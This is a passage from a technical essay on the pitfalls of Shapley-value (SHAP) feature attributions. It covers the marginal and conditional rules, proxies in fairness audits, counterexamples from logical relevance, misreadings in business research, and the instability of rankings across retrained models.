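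| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 11x₁ − 10x₂ | 5.5 | −5 |

The conditional rule gives both features 0.25 in every row, so its results don't distinguish the models. That is a drawback for a developer who wants to know that the last model would return 11 or −10 if the inputs ever disagreed. For someone who only wants to understand predictions about real people, though, 5.5 and −5 are far too large as shares of a difference of 0.5. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* attributes this objection to the statisticians Aas, Jullum and Løland, who made it in the context of risk management. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* likewise argues that combining cases in this way is justified only if all the features are independent.

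The only safe inference is that a nonzero value under the marginal rule means the output depends on the feature. As the example shows, that dependence may be limited to inputs that never occur.

### Extra modelling and duplicate features

In theory, the conditional rule avoids impossible inputs, but the analyst has to know how the features are related. Every coalition has its own conditional distribution, and 20 features form more than a million coalitions. The explanation then depends on a model of the data as well as on the model being explained.

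One shortcut is to average the predictions for all cases in the data that share the known values. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this fails with continuous measurements, because often no other case has exactly the same value. Whichever feature becomes known first then identifies the case and gets the whole difference between its prediction and the average, and the rest get nothing. Averaging over all orders therefore gives every feature the same Shapley value. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to the diabetes data produced this result for all ten features, including the seven that the model ignored. One can treat nearly equal values as equal, but the Shapley values then depend on how close two values must be to count as equal.

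The R package shapr offers many better estimators, but *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) points out that shapr doesn't provide confidence intervals with established guarantees for its results. The paper supplies such intervals for one measure of global importance.

A more basic difficulty remains even if we know every distribution exactly. Kumar and colleagues derive what happens when a dataset with features A and B gains a third column, C, that always equals B. Write Δ(A, B) for what A adds once B is known, and Δ(A, ∅) for what it adds when nothing is known. With two features, each comes first in half the orders:

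φ_A = ½ Δ(A, ∅) + ½ Δ(A, B)
φ_B = ½ Δ(B, ∅) + ½ Δ(B, A)

With three features there are six orders. A comes first in two of them. In the other four, B or C is already known, and knowing either one is as good as knowing both. B comes first in two orders and follows A alone in one. In the remaining three, C is already known and B adds nothing. This gives

φ_A = ⅓ Δ(A, ∅) + ⅔ Δ(A, B)
φ_B = φ_C = ⅓ Δ(B, ∅) + ⅙ Δ(B, A).

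We can apply this to the model that returns x₁, with inputs that agree 90% of the time, by adding a copy of x₂:

| | Without the copy | With the copy |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.3 | 0.233 |
| x₂ | 0.2 | 0.133 |
| Copy of x₂ | – | 0.133 |

The model uses neither x₂ nor the copy, but together they now get 0.267, more than x₁, the only feature it uses. With nine identical columns in place of one, x₁ would get only 0.14. In the two-coin model, a duplicate instead lowered the pair's total. A duplicate makes it more likely that its information is added before the other feature, which raises the total credit for the duplicated columns when the features overlap, as here, and lowers it when they reinforce each other, as the coins do.

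Under the marginal rule, the copy changes nothing as long as the model ignores it. If the analyst retrains the model with the extra column, the new model may use both columns, so the values can change under either rule. Some variants of the method use causal knowledge to decide which of two related features should get the credit.

### What the SHAP software computes

Readers can't tell from a SHAP chart or the method's published definition which rule the software applied. In a table comparing what each method is supposed to calculate with what it estimates, Kumar and colleagues list a mismatch for KernelSHAP, the general-purpose method from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper. Its definition uses the conditional rule, but its algorithm applies the marginal rule, which the current documentation of SHAP's KernelExplainer still describes.

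For tree models, the default depends on what the analyst supplies. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date a revision of this setting to version 0.47, from March 2025. Since then, TreeExplainer's default option has been "auto", which applies the marginal rule if the analyst provides reference data and a method called "tree_path_dependent" otherwise. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* describes the marginal rule as the default in recent releases, which is true only when the analyst provides reference data. Two analysts using the default setting on the same model can therefore get values computed under different rules.

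The path-dependent method needs no reference data. When a tree splits on an absent feature, the method follows both branches and weights them by the number of training cases that went each way. Kumar and colleagues classify it as conditional, but note that it can't give credit to features outside the model, because the trees contain no information about them. It can still give credit to a feature that doesn't affect the output. Suppose a tree first splits on x₂ and then, in both branches, splits on x₁ and returns x₁. With the 90% data, the method gives x₁ a value of 0.3 and x₂ a value of 0.2. If the tree splits only on x₁, the values are 0.5 and 0, even though both trees return the same output for every input.

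For linear models, the choice depends on the "masker", the component that fills in absent features. According to the documentation of SHAP's LinearExplainer, the Independent and Partition maskers follow the marginal rule, which gives results that are "true to the model", and the Impute masker follows the conditional rule, which gives results that are "true to the data". Chen and colleagues use the same terms.

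### Protected attributes and proxies

These differences matter most when an auditor checks the Shapley value of a protected attribute such as sex or race. Suppose a lender's model approves (1) applicants with an unbroken full-time career and refuses (0) everyone else. Let x₁ be 1 for applicants with such a career and 0 for the rest, and let x₂ be 1 for men and 0 for women. The two features agree 90% of the time, as before, so the model approves 90% of men and 10% of women.

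Under the marginal rule, sex has a Shapley value of zero for every applicant. The zero is correct, since the model doesn't use sex, but it doesn't rule out a proxy, another feature that carries much of the same information. The classic example is redlining, where lenders refuse loans to whole neighbourhoods and the address serves as a proxy for race. Here the proxy is the career history, which gets all the credit.

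The conditional rule gives sex a value of 0.2 for an approved man with an unbroken career and −0.2 for a refused woman without one. Chen and colleagues say this could help detect that a model depends implicitly on an attribute its developers left out, though they add that simpler tools such as correlation analysis can also find proxies. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor may wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to the attribute itself. Which view fits depends on whether the audit concerns the model's inputs or its effects on men and women. Either way, the values don't show whether the lender has a legitimate reason to consider career breaks.

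The size of the value is also hard to interpret. If the data include a form of address that always matches the applicant's sex, the conditional value of sex falls from 0.2 to 0.133, even though the same applicants get loans. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same model could differ for this reason.

Even a value of zero under the conditional rule doesn't show that a model is free of discrimination. In the model 3x₁ − 2x₂, sex has a value of zero for a man with an unbroken career. Yet the model subtracts 2 from every man's score, and men still score higher on average, at 0.7 against 0.3 for women. A company can also deliberately make a discriminatory model's explanations look harmless.

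An auditor can investigate each of these issues more directly. They can test whether the model uses sex as an input by switching that input for many applicants, keeping everything else fixed, and checking whether any output changes. They can compare approval rates for men and women, here 90% and 10%, to see whether the two groups are treated differently overall. They can also look for possible proxies by trying to predict the protected attribute from the other inputs. In this example, career history alone identifies an applicant's sex correctly 90% of the time.

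## Reading the ranking as the model's reasons: small decision trees

When a lender explains a refusal by listing the features with the highest SHAP scores, the applicant may take the top feature as the main reason. This can be wrong even when the features are independent, so that the marginal and conditional rules give the same values. One feature can determine a prediction by itself and have a Shapley value of zero, while a feature that made no difference to the outcome ranks first.

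### A deciding feature with a value of zero

Take a model with two independent inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 |

The case to explain is x₁ = x₂ = 1. When x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is, so most people who saw the table would say the model returned 1 because x₁ is 1.

The average output is 1.5 overall, 1 when x₁ = 1, and 0.5 when x₂ = 1. Learning x₁ lowers the expected output by 0.5 if x₁ comes first and raises it by 0.5 if x₁ comes second, which averages to a Shapley value of 0. Learning x₂ lowers the expected output by 1 if x₂ comes first and doesn't change it if x₂ comes second, so the Shapley value of x₂ is −0.5.

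Comparing the case with each possible input separately shows where these numbers come from:

| Reference case (x₁, x₂) | Its output | Value of x₁ | Value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 4 | −1 | −2 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

x₁ matters in both comparisons where it differs, but in opposite directions. x₂ owes its whole value to the last comparison, with an input for which the model returns 4.

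This example belongs to a family from *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024). The two outputs for x₁ = 0 are 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, where α can be any nonzero number (here it is −0.5). The Shapley value of x₁ is always 0 and that of x₂ is α, so x₂, the wrong feature, can get any nonzero amount of credit.

### The honours student

In *Explainability is Not a Game* (2024), an article in Communications of the ACM, Marques-Silva and Huang present two decision trees with the same problem. A small college predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up, from 0 to 7. The features are whether the student is an honours student, whether the student's home is urban, and whether the field of study is humanities, arts or sciences. Both trees predict 1 for every honours student, and they differ only for arts students without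 honours:

| Students without honours | First tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|
| Arts, urban home | 7 | 3 |
| Arts, non-urban home | 4 | 2 |
| Humanities or sciences | 0 | 0 |

The prediction to explain is the 1 for an honours student from an urban home who studies sciences.

Marques-Silva and Huang use a definition from logic to determine which features count as reasons. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their values in this case guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. An abductive explanation is a minimal sufficient set, which means that dropping any feature from it breaks the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. Without minimality, every feature would be relevant, because the set of all features is always sufficient.

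A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction when we vary them and keep the rest fixed. A feature appears in some contrastive explanation exactly when it appears in some abductive one, so an irrelevant feature is never needed to guarantee a prediction or to change it.

For the student, honours status alone is sufficient to determine the prediction, so it is the only relevant feature in both trees. The Shapley values below are calculated with all twelve combinations of the features equally likely.

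| Feature | Relevant? | Value in first tree | Value in second tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours student | Yes | 0 | 0.278 |
| Urban home | No | 0.083 | 0.028 |
| Studies sciences | No | −0.5 | −0.222 |
| Prediction minus average | | −0.417 | 0.083 |

In the first tree, field of study ranks first and honours status ranks last, with a Shapley value of zero. In the second, honours status has the largest value. The ranking reverses because the predictions for arts students without honours change, although this student has honours and does not study arts.

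The marginal contributions explain the reversal, though Marques-Silva and Huang call the reason "inscrutable". In the first tree, learning that the student has honours lowers the average prediction from 1.42 to 1. Among science students, the same information raises it from 0.5 to 1. Over all coalitions, the positive and negative contributions of honours status cancel out exactly. In the second tree, the overall average is 0.92 and none of the contributions is negative.

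The −0.5 for sciences reasonably explains why the first tree predicts less than the average of 1.42, since the tree predicts few activities for science students in general. It doesn't explain why the tree predicts 1 for this student. A more useful reference for that is an otherwise identical student without honours, for whom the tree predicts 0. Honours status then accounts for the entire difference.

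### All Boolean functions of four features

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) tested how common such cases are by checking every function that turns four yes-or-no features into a yes-or-no output. The 65,536 functions have 16 possible inputs each, which gives slightly more than a million combinations. For each combination, they calculated exact Shapley values, with all inputs equally likely, and compared the absolute values with the features' relevance.

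| Disagreement | Functions with at least one such case |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero value | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature has a value of zero | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero value and a relevant one has zero | 3.96% |

These percentages count a function even if the disagreement occurs on only one of its 16 inputs. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in about 10% of individual cases (105,184). The complete failure seen in the first tree, where every relevant feature has a value of zero and every irrelevant feature has a nonzero value, never occurs in these functions.

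Later that year, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proved that the disagreements in the table can occur with any number of features. It also proved lower bounds on the number of functions affected, but these are too loose to show much about how often the disagreements occur. With four features, the bound on the number of functions that give an irrelevant feature a nonzero Shapley value is below 256, while the enumeration had found 65,320 such functions.

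One of their constructions can be described as an alarm that sounds if the power is on and exactly one of three sensors is off. In the case being explained, the power and all three sensors are on, so the alarm is silent. The only abductive explanation is that all three sensors are on, since this keeps the alarm silent with or without power. Yet the power has a Shapley value of 0.172, which is larger in magnitude than each sensor's value of −0.120.

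The signs make this less strange. The output is 1 if the alarm sounds, and having the power on doubles the probability of that from 3/16 to 3/8. The power therefore makes silence less likely, and the three sensors explain the silence. Someone who ranks features by absolute value, as bar charts of SHAP values usually do, would take the power to be the main reason for the silence. Huang and Marques-Silva also warn against relying on the sign, because readers may wrongly conclude that switching the power off could set off the alarm, when it would keep the alarm silent.

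### A diagnosis and a melon

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, tested two decision trees from the literature that they had not constructed themselves. One diagnoses meningococcal disease from nine features, and the other is a textbook example that judges whether a watermelon is ripe. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 151 of 768 cases (20%) for the first tree and 82 of 486 (17%) for the second. In four decision graphs built from other public datasets, this happened in 11.5% to 32% of the cases they tested.

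The 768 cases are all possible combinations of the nine features. Some may rarely occur in a clinic, so the 20% is not a share of real patients. The averages used to compute the Shapley values also give each combination the same weight.

The tree diagnoses the disease in a patient who is older than five, lives in a rural area, isn't vomiting and has no petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin). This diagnosis has two abductive explanations, age with area and age with vomiting.

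| Feature | Relevant? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Older than five | Yes | 0.357 |
| No petechiae | No | −0.143 |
| Not vomiting | Yes | 0.045 |
| Rural area | Yes | 0.045 |

(The other five features are irrelevant and have values between −0.018 and 0.001.)

The absence of petechiae ranks second by absolute value, but its value is negative because petechiae alone would be sufficient for the diagnosis. If we list only the features that raise the score, the three relevant ones come first. So ranking by signed values would have avoided the error for this patient. It would not always do so, because a relevant feature can have a value of exactly zero. This happened in two of the 768 cases, and also with the only relevant feature in the first student tree.

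All these results concern exact Shapley values. The SHAP software usually estimates them, which can add further errors. In the February 2023 report, Huang and Marques-Silva compared SHAP's rankings with the exact ones for 3,200 cases from six datasets, and the full order matched in only 3.5% of cases. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, because a small sampling error can swap two features with nearly equal values.

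### Class labels as numbers

The objection that a classifier's labels are only names does not apply to the college example, where the labels are counts and averaging them makes sense. If 0, 1, 4 and 7 instead stood for four types of student, their average would be meaningless, and renumbering the types would change every Shapley value. However, analysts who explain a classifier usually explain the probability or score of one class.

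Doing this resolves the example. If the output is 1 when the tree predicts one activity and 0 otherwise, it is identical to honours status, because both trees predict one activity for honours students and nobody else. Honours then has a Shapley value of 0.5 in both trees, and the other two features have values of zero.

The objection doesn't rule out the Boolean functions, however, because their output is already 1 for one class and 0 for the other, and the power still ranks above the sensors.

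Létoffé and colleagues answered the objection with models whose output is an ordinary number. A model's Shapley values depend only on its expected output for each coalition of features, and two features form just four coalitions. Models with the same four expected outputs therefore have the same Shapley values, however smooth they are. Létoffé and colleagues built a model with two inputs between 0 and 2 that has the same four expected outputs as the two-feature family and returns 1 whenever x₁ = 1, whatever x₂ is. At (1, 1), x₁ again has a Shapley value of zero and x₂ does not.

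This model is Lipschitz continuous, which means its output can change only so fast as its inputs change. Researchers value this property because it protects a model against tiny manipulations of its inputs. Létoffé and colleagues also outline how to remove the remaining kinks by replacing the function in a narrow strip around each one with a polynomial that has the same average there, so the four expected outputs don't change.

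When the output is a number, judging whether a feature is relevant requires choosing a tolerance within which two outputs count as the same, because almost any change to an input moves the output a little. A feature may be relevant to a predicted house price if the tolerance is €100 and irrelevant if it is €10,000.

### Two meanings of importance

A defender of Shapley values can reply that they compare a prediction with an average, so predictions for other students are supposed to affect them, and that nobody defined them as a measure of logical relevance. On this view, the disagreement between the two measures is no more surprising than one between the mean and the median.

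Marques-Silva and Huang anticipate part of this reply. They concede that a mere difference between two measures would not be a serious problem, but argue that an irrelevant feature should have no importance, because it can take any value without affecting the prediction. They also quote the promise in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 paper that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get a contribution of zero.

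The quotation supports their case less than it seems to. The promise is based on the dummy axiom, which doesn't apply to x₂ in the two-feature model, because x₂ changes the output from 4 to 0 when x₁ is 0. But a reader who sees "no influence on the prediction" will probably think of this prediction, for which x₂ made no difference. The counterexamples therefore refute a common interpretation of Shapley values, which proponents' wording encouraged, but they don't reveal an error in the mathematics.

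Much of this debate has taken place within one group of researchers. NeurIPS rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* in 2023, and Huang and Marques-Silva encourage readers to consult the public reviews. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, an overview by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) of their work, quotes a 2025 defence of SHAP by He and Shaposhnik, who are outside the group. They wrote that SHAP had proved effective and contributed to significant discoveries, and noted that Lundberg and Lee's paper had more than 34,000 citations.

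Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity can't establish rigour, and call for a reassessment of the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on SHAP. They also reject the suggestion that domain experts should check SHAP's results, because they consider such checks error-prone for complex models. Their first point is fair, since the number of citations doesn't show whether a ranking identifies the reasons for a prediction. But their call for reassessment is too broad, because a study that used SHAP values to find informative measurements, and then confirmed them in new data, doesn't depend on logical relevance.

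### Replacement scores

The group has also proposed an alternative, which Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025) introduced in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*. The formula with its average over all orders stays the same, and only the value function changes:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose we explain whether a classifier keeps its prediction when we fix the features in a set S. The usual value function is the share of inputs with those features fixed that get the same prediction. The new value function replaces every share below 100% with zero. When features are added one at a time in a given order, a feature therefore gets credit only if adding it makes the set sufficient to guarantee the prediction.

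| Case | Usual Shapley values | Replacement scores |
|---|---|---|
| Student, first tree | Honours 0, urban home 0.083, sciences −0.5 | Honours 1, others 0 |
| Silent alarm | Each sensor −0.120, power 0.172 | Each sensor 1/3, power 0 |
| Patient | Age 0.357, no petechiae −0.143, not vomiting and rural area 0.045 each | Age 2/3, not vomiting and rural area 1/6 each, others 0 |

A feature now has a score of zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Renaming the classes doesn't change the scores, and the classes don't need to be numbers.

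Despite these advantages, the scores no longer show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, or by how much, because they are never negative and always sum to 1. A set of features that keeps the prediction the same for 999 of 1,000 inputs also counts as worthless, even though the one exception may be a combination of values that never occurs in reality, like the impossible inputs that cause trouble for the marginal rule.

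The scores can also be hard to compute. Finding the relevant features is quick for a single decision tree, but Huang and Marques-Silva point out that it is NP-complete for a broader class of logical circuits. Unless P = NP, then, no fast algorithm can exactly compute a Shapley-style score that respects relevance for those circuits. The group's software, nuSHAP, estimates the scores by sampling. For complex models it also checks sufficiency only within a sample of inputs, so the guarantee doesn't cover inputs outside it.

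The scores depend on the sample, and the overview allows the training data to be used as the sample. With continuous measurements, exact matching then fails as it does for the conditional rule. Each feature is sufficient by itself within the sample, so all features get the same score.

Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using the same sampled inputs for both. They measured the overlap of the top five features on a scale from 0 to 1, with most of the weight on the first three. When features were ranked by absolute SHAP value, the average overlap was 0.84 for the iris dataset, 0.69 for another small dataset, 0.31 for census data on income, and close to 0 for images of handwritten digits. They summarise this as essentially no correlation, which fits the digits but not the small datasets. However, the iris data has only four features, so even two random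 rankings would overlap considerably. The comparison also can't show which ranking is better, because the two methods measure different things.

A simpler way to check what determined a prediction is to fix the top-ranked features at their values in this case, draw the others from the reference data, and count how often the prediction stays the same. For the student in the first tree, fixing the two features with the largest Shapley values preserves the prediction only half the time, while fixing honours status alone always preserves it.

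### Equal shares and what they leave out

A ranking can also fail to separate the features at all, as in the product model of Kumar and colleagues. If three independent features with a mean of zero have values of 10, 2 and 0.1, the prediction is 2 and each feature has a Shapley value of 2/3. The tie is defensible, because doubling any of the three would double the prediction. But a reader could easily mistake the equal values for separate contributions of 2/3, when no feature adds anything until the other two are known.

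In *Shapley residuals* (2021), Kumar and three co-authors proposed a measure of what such a summary loses. Their method treats each coalition as a point and connects two points if the coalitions differ by one feature. It labels each connection where feature i joins with the amount i adds, and labels all the others 0. It then assigns each point a number, with 0 for the empty coalition, so that the differences between connected points match the labels as closely as possible in the least-squares sense. The number at the full coalition is the Shapley value of i, and the remaining errors are its Shapley residual.

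The errors are all zero exactly when the feature adds the same amount to every coalition, as in an additive model under the marginal rule. With two features, the size of the residual (the square root of the sum of squared errors) is half the gap between the feature's two marginal contributions:

| Model and feature | Marginal contributions | Shapley value | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-coin model without interaction, coin a | 2 and 2 | 2 | 0 |
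| Two-coin model, coin a | 3.5 and 5 | 4.25 | 0.75 |
| Product of two features, prediction 2, either feature | 0 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Model with outputs 1, 1, 0 and 4, x₁ | −0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the residual shows that the value of zero is an average of contributions that cancel out. But it doesn't show which feature determined the prediction, because x₂ also has a residual of 0.5.

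## Reading an explanation of the model as a finding about the data: business research

Many researchers who calculate Shapley values have little interest in the model itself. A marketing researcher might train a model to predict which customers will cancel a subscription, find that the number of complaints has the highest global importance, and report that complaints are the factor most closely associated with cancelling. But the Shapley values describe the model's predictions, so this claim about customers is right only if the model has learned how complaints and cancellations are related in the data. Even an accurate model may not have learned this.

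No causal claim is involved yet. "Customers who complain more are more likely to cancel" can be true even if complaining makes nobody cancel.

### 181 business papers

Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed how business researchers interpret SHAP and LIME. The 2026 revision covers 181 studies that make substantial use of either method. They searched a large database of journal articles and a repository of working papers, and read through the results until they had 150 suitable studies. They then searched the leading journals separately and found 56 studies, some of which were already among the 150.

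The researchers and a language model, GPT-5.2, both classified each study, and the researchers reread those on which they disagreed. A study counted as misuse if it described SHAP or LIME results as facts about the real outcome, based recommendations on them, and never limited them to the model. "Feature X increases the predicted probability" was acceptable, while "X is associated with higher Y" was not. (The stated rule also requires a severity rating of 4, but the scale in the published instructions ends at 3, so nobody could repeat the classification exactly.)

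By this standard, 42.5% of the studies misused the explanations. The share was 16.1% in the leading journals, which implies about 54% in the rest. One study took SHAP values as a sign of which smartphone features customers prefer, and another recommended machine learning with SHAP as an "alternative to OLS", the standard method of linear regression. Because the search stopped at 150 studies, the percentages are only a rough guide to business research.

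### How often the reading is right

The true relationship is unknown in real data, so Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets, each with 5,000 cases and a yes-or-no outcome. They varied the number of features (10, 20 or 30), the correlation between one pair of features (0, 0.5 or 1), the number of squared terms (0, 5 or 10) and the number of interactions (0, 5 or 10). For each dataset they tuned several types of model, kept the one that predicted best, and compared its Shapley values with G, the formula that generated the data.

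They measured agreement in two ways:

- Direction. They shifted one feature of a case by one, two or three standard deviations up or down and kept the others fixed. The score is the share of shifts for which the feature's Shapley value and the output of G moved in the same direction. Where G hardly changed, the Shapley value had to stay nearly the same too.
- Strength. They ranked the features by mean absolute Shapley value, once for the fitted model and once for G. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists, which is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the lists are unrelated.

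The strength score compares two lists of Shapley values that differ only in the function explained, so it measures only the step from model to data. The direction score is also affected by the what-if misreading, so even a model identical to G could score below 1 when features interact.

SHAP scored well on average on both measures, and it recovered direction better than LIME did. But its scores were much lower on some datasets, and its strength score fell to about 0.5 on the worst ones. A researcher with only one real dataset can't tell whether it is one of those where SHAP does poorly.

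When Wang and colleagues trained models of varying quality on the same datasets, each additional five percentage points of accuracy raised SHAP's direction score by 0.104 on average. Among the properties of the data, correlation between features did the most harm. The simulations may understate this problem, because each dataset had only one correlated pair of features, while customer data often contain many. However, a correlation of 1 makes the two features identical, so no method could recover their separate roles from the data.

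Another remedy, increasing the reference data from 500 to 2,000 cases, made no significant difference. It is unclear whether averaging SHAP values over ten accurate models helps, because the main text reports that this improved the direction score, while the appendix reports that it significantly lowered the score.

### Near-duplicate predictors

Accurate models can give misleading explanations because many different models often predict about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

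Suppose a company wants to explain customers' spending by the number of visits to its app, x₁, and the minutes spent in it, x₂. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.99. Average spending is x₁ + x₂ in some unit, and individual customers vary around it with a variance of 4. The table compares the true formula with three other models, using the marginal rule:

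| Model | Variance explained | Global importance of x₁ | Global importance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ (true) | 49.9% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2x₁ | 49.6% | 1.60 | 0 |
| 2x₂ | 49.6% | 0 | 1.60 |
| 3x₁ − x₂ | 48.9% | 2.39 | 0.80 |

The models are almost equally accurate, but they would support very different statements about customers. In the last model, more minutes lower the predicted spending.

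Suppose we fit a linear regression to 1,000 customers. The sum of the two coefficients has a standard error of only 0.06, but their difference has one of 0.89. We can therefore estimate quite precisely how much the two features contribute together, but learn very little about how to divide that contribution between them. Because the true coefficients are equal, each feature would rank first in half of all samples. Even if they were 1.5 and 0.5, the ranking would be wrong in about 13% of samples. A regression table would show this uncertainty by giving each coefficient a standard error of 0.45, but a bar chart of the same model's Shapley values doesn't show it.

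The conditional rule would give the two features almost equal credit in all four models, but it would also do so if spending depended on visits alone.

Wang and colleagues also found such disagreement in their simulations. For each dataset, they took the ten most accurate models, whose accuracies were within three percentage points of one another, and ranked the features for each model. A feature's best and worst ranks differed on average by about 10% of the number of features, or two places when there are 20 features. Some differences were much larger. For example, one feature ranked first in one model and eleventh of 20 in another.

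### The order of the trees

Linear regression always gives the same coefficients for the same data. With gradient boosting, a popular method for tabular data, the ranking can also depend on the random seed, the number that determines the random choices during training.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, propose that when two features are nearly interchangeable, gradient boosting concentrates credit on the one it happens to use first. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, and each tree predicts the errors that the earlier trees left. A tiny difference decides which of the two features the first tree uses. That tree removes part of the signal the features share, and the remaining errors slightly favour the feature already in use, an advantage that builds up over many trees.

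They tested this on simulated data with 50 features in ten groups of five. As they added trees to a single model, the importance within a group became more concentrated on one feature. When they spread the same number of trees over independently trained models and averaged the Shapley values, the concentration stayed the same.

They also repeated the whole procedure 50 times and measured stability as the rank correlation between two runs' importance rankings, averaged over all pairs of runs. DASH, their own method, trains 200 models with varied settings, selects accurate ones that rely on different features, and averages their SHAP values.

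| Method | Simulated data, correlation 0 | Simulated data, correlation 0.9 | Breast cancer data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 tuned models | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.376 |
| One model with about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.938 | – |
| Average of 30 models with different seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.862 |
| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.925 |

The simulated groups differ so much in strength that most of the order is easy to find, so the figures are less reassuring than they look. The top of the list was less stable. At a correlation of 0.9, the overlap between the top five features of two runs was about 0.55 for the best of 30 models and 0.92 for the average over seeds.

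The breast cancer data have 30 features, and 21 pairs of them have absolute correlations above 0.9, including the radius, perimeter and area of the cell nuclei. Here the data stayed the same in every run, so the 0.376 is due to retraining alone. The California house price data have only eight features and milder correlations. On these data, the best single model already reached 0.969, and DASH did not improve on it significantly.

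In another experiment, Caraker and colleagues combined seven simulated datasets with seven training seeds to separate the two sources of variation. For the best single model, the seed accounted for 40.6% of the variance in importance and the dataset for 37.6%, with the rest due to interaction and noise. A researcher who only retrains on the same data, or only draws new samples with a fixed seed, therefore misses a large part of the uncertainty.

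The very large model is weaker evidence for the mechanism than it appears from the table. It was the least stable model even when the features were uncorrelated and none could take over another's signal, and it also predicted worse than the others. Something other than the order of the trees must contribute to its instability.

A stable ranking can also be wrong. Random forests, whose trees are independent of one another, had the most stable rankings for the house prices (0.998) but clearly worse predictions. Averaging also tends to spread credit over correlated features, which is misleading if only one of them matters. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that they measure accuracy on simulated data by treating equal shares of credit as the correct answer.

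They also discuss a 2026 paper by Hwang, Lee and colleagues, who use the term "explanation multiplicity" for different, equally valid SHAP explanations of the same decision. These can come from retraining the model or from randomness in the explanation method itself. They say the choice of measure matters when comparing explanations, because the distance between two sets of SHAP values can be close to zero even when the top feature changes often.

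### Faithful, stable and complete rankings

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts feature j above feature k whenever j is more important in the model. A stable ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce, and a complete ranking has no ties.

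Suppose feature j is more important than feature k in one model and less important in another. A complete ranking puts one of them first, say j. If the ranking is stable, it also puts j first for the second model, where k is more important, so it is unfaithful to that model. This completes the proof, which was also verified with the proof checker Lean. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, so its practical importance depends on how often models disagree, and by how much.

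If two features are interchangeable in the population and the training procedure treats them alike, each ranks above the other in half of the runs, which is why Caraker and colleagues compare the ranking to a coin flip. Few real features are exactly interchangeable, and the ranking becomes less random as their roles differ more. For gradient boosting, Caraker and colleagues derive that the feature used first should be 1/(1 − ρ²) times as important as the other, where ρ is their correlation, or 5.3 times as important when ρ is 0.9. But when they counted how often the trees used each feature, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees, so the formula greatly overstates the effect in these experiments.

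They also report unstable importance in 68% of 77 public datasets. This figure counts datasets, so it doesn't show how many features change rank in each one, or whether those features rank near the top.

The paper's introduction wrongly describes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that no method can satisfy both completeness (here meaning the efficiency axiom) and linearity. The theorem is about methods that satisfy both.

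### Bars without margins of error

A bar chart of mean absolute Shapley values contains no significance test. Absolute values can't be negative, so even a feature unrelated to the outcome normally gets a bar. If we add a column of random numbers to the regression on 1,000 customers, its true importance is zero, but the expected height of its bar is about 0.04. Explaining more customers with the same model doesn't remove this error, because the error is in the coefficient.

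Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, provide confidence intervals for global importance. They estimate

θⱼ = E[ |φⱼ(X)|ᵖ ],

where p = 1 gives the mean absolute Shapley value and p = 2 the mean squared one. Here φⱼ is the Shapley value under the marginal rule, but for the function μ₀(x) = E[Y | X = x], the true average outcome of cases with features x. The definition contains no fitted model, so θⱼ is a property of the population and doesn't depend on anyone's training run.

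If we estimate the average absolute Shapley value by training a model and averaging its absolute Shapley values, the model's errors carry over into the estimate. An ordinary confidence interval around it would be valid only if those errors shrank faster than 1/√n as the number of cases n grows, which no realistic method achieves. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore add terms that correct for errors in the estimated regression and in the estimated Shapley values. They also replace the absolute value, which has a kink at zero, with a smooth approximation, which they tune so that the interval is still valid for the original quantity.

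The guarantee requires that the combinations created by the marginal rule also occur in the population, and not too rarely relative to how often the rule creates them. This excludes exact duplicates, but also more ordinary data. For two normally distributed features, the condition already fails at a correlation of 0.5 because some combinations become too rare. So the theory doesn't cover the app example, where a researcher would most need an interval.

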